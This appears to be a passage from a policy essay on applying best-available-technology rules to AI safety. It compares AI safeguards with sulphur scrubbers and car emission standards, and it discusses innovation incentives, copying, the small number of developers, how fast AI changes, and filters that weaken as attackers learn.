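The most important difference is that AI has no large, separate industry selling safeguards. Scrubber makers could invent and sell better scrubbers, and lobby for stricter limits, without having to obey those limits themselves. Some companies test and protect AI systems, but developers create most of the strongest safeguards and build them into their own models. If the regulated firms are also the main inventors, a BAT rule gives them the same incentive as the inventor in the factory example.

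Copying makes this worse because, as Arbel points out, a developer that publishes a better safety method pays for the research while its competitors use the result for free. This helps the method spread but discourages developers from inventing the next one. Volvo gained a lasting reputation for safety after letting other car makers use its three-point seat belt in 1959, but an AI developer would find it harder to build a reputation on a filter that users never notice.

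Arbel would reward the inventors directly, with tax credits for safety research and patents that competitors could license at modest rates. This could fix the weakest part of a BAT rule. But tax officials would struggle to tell safety research from work on making models more capable, since the two often overlap. The scrubber record also suggests that money for research isn't enough. American government laboratories had studied scrubbers since the 1950s, but private inventors took almost no interest until a national rule meant they would have customers.

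The small number of AI developers also reduces the reward for inventing a safety technique. A supplier could sell the invented technique to a hundred factories for a total of $160,000 a year, but five buyers would bring in at most $8,000 a year, which might not cover the research. There are also fewer places to learn from experience. Taylor and colleagues could measure falling costs across 88 power stations because each had years of comparable records. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for AI while a handful of developers each use their own methods and publish selected results.

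AI also changes too fast for the usual timetable. The full hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits for cars took about a decade to arrive, and the delay was tolerable because a 1980 car polluted in much the same way as a 1970 one. An AI developer given ten years to reach a safety target would release many generations of models, and each could create dangers the target didn't cover. Taylor and colleagues suggest revisiting standards about every five years so that inventors can expect them to tighten. The interval would have to be far shorter for AI, which strengthens the ratchet effect.

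Finally, AI safeguards can become less effective as attackers learn. By contrast, a scrubber that removed 95% of sulphur dioxide in 1989 would still do so today if maintained, so each invention added to the last. If new attacks double the share of dangerous requests that gets past an AI filter every year, a developer has to halve that share every year just to keep it constant. Innovation could therefore look rapid, judged by patents, papers and falling costs, while users were no safer.
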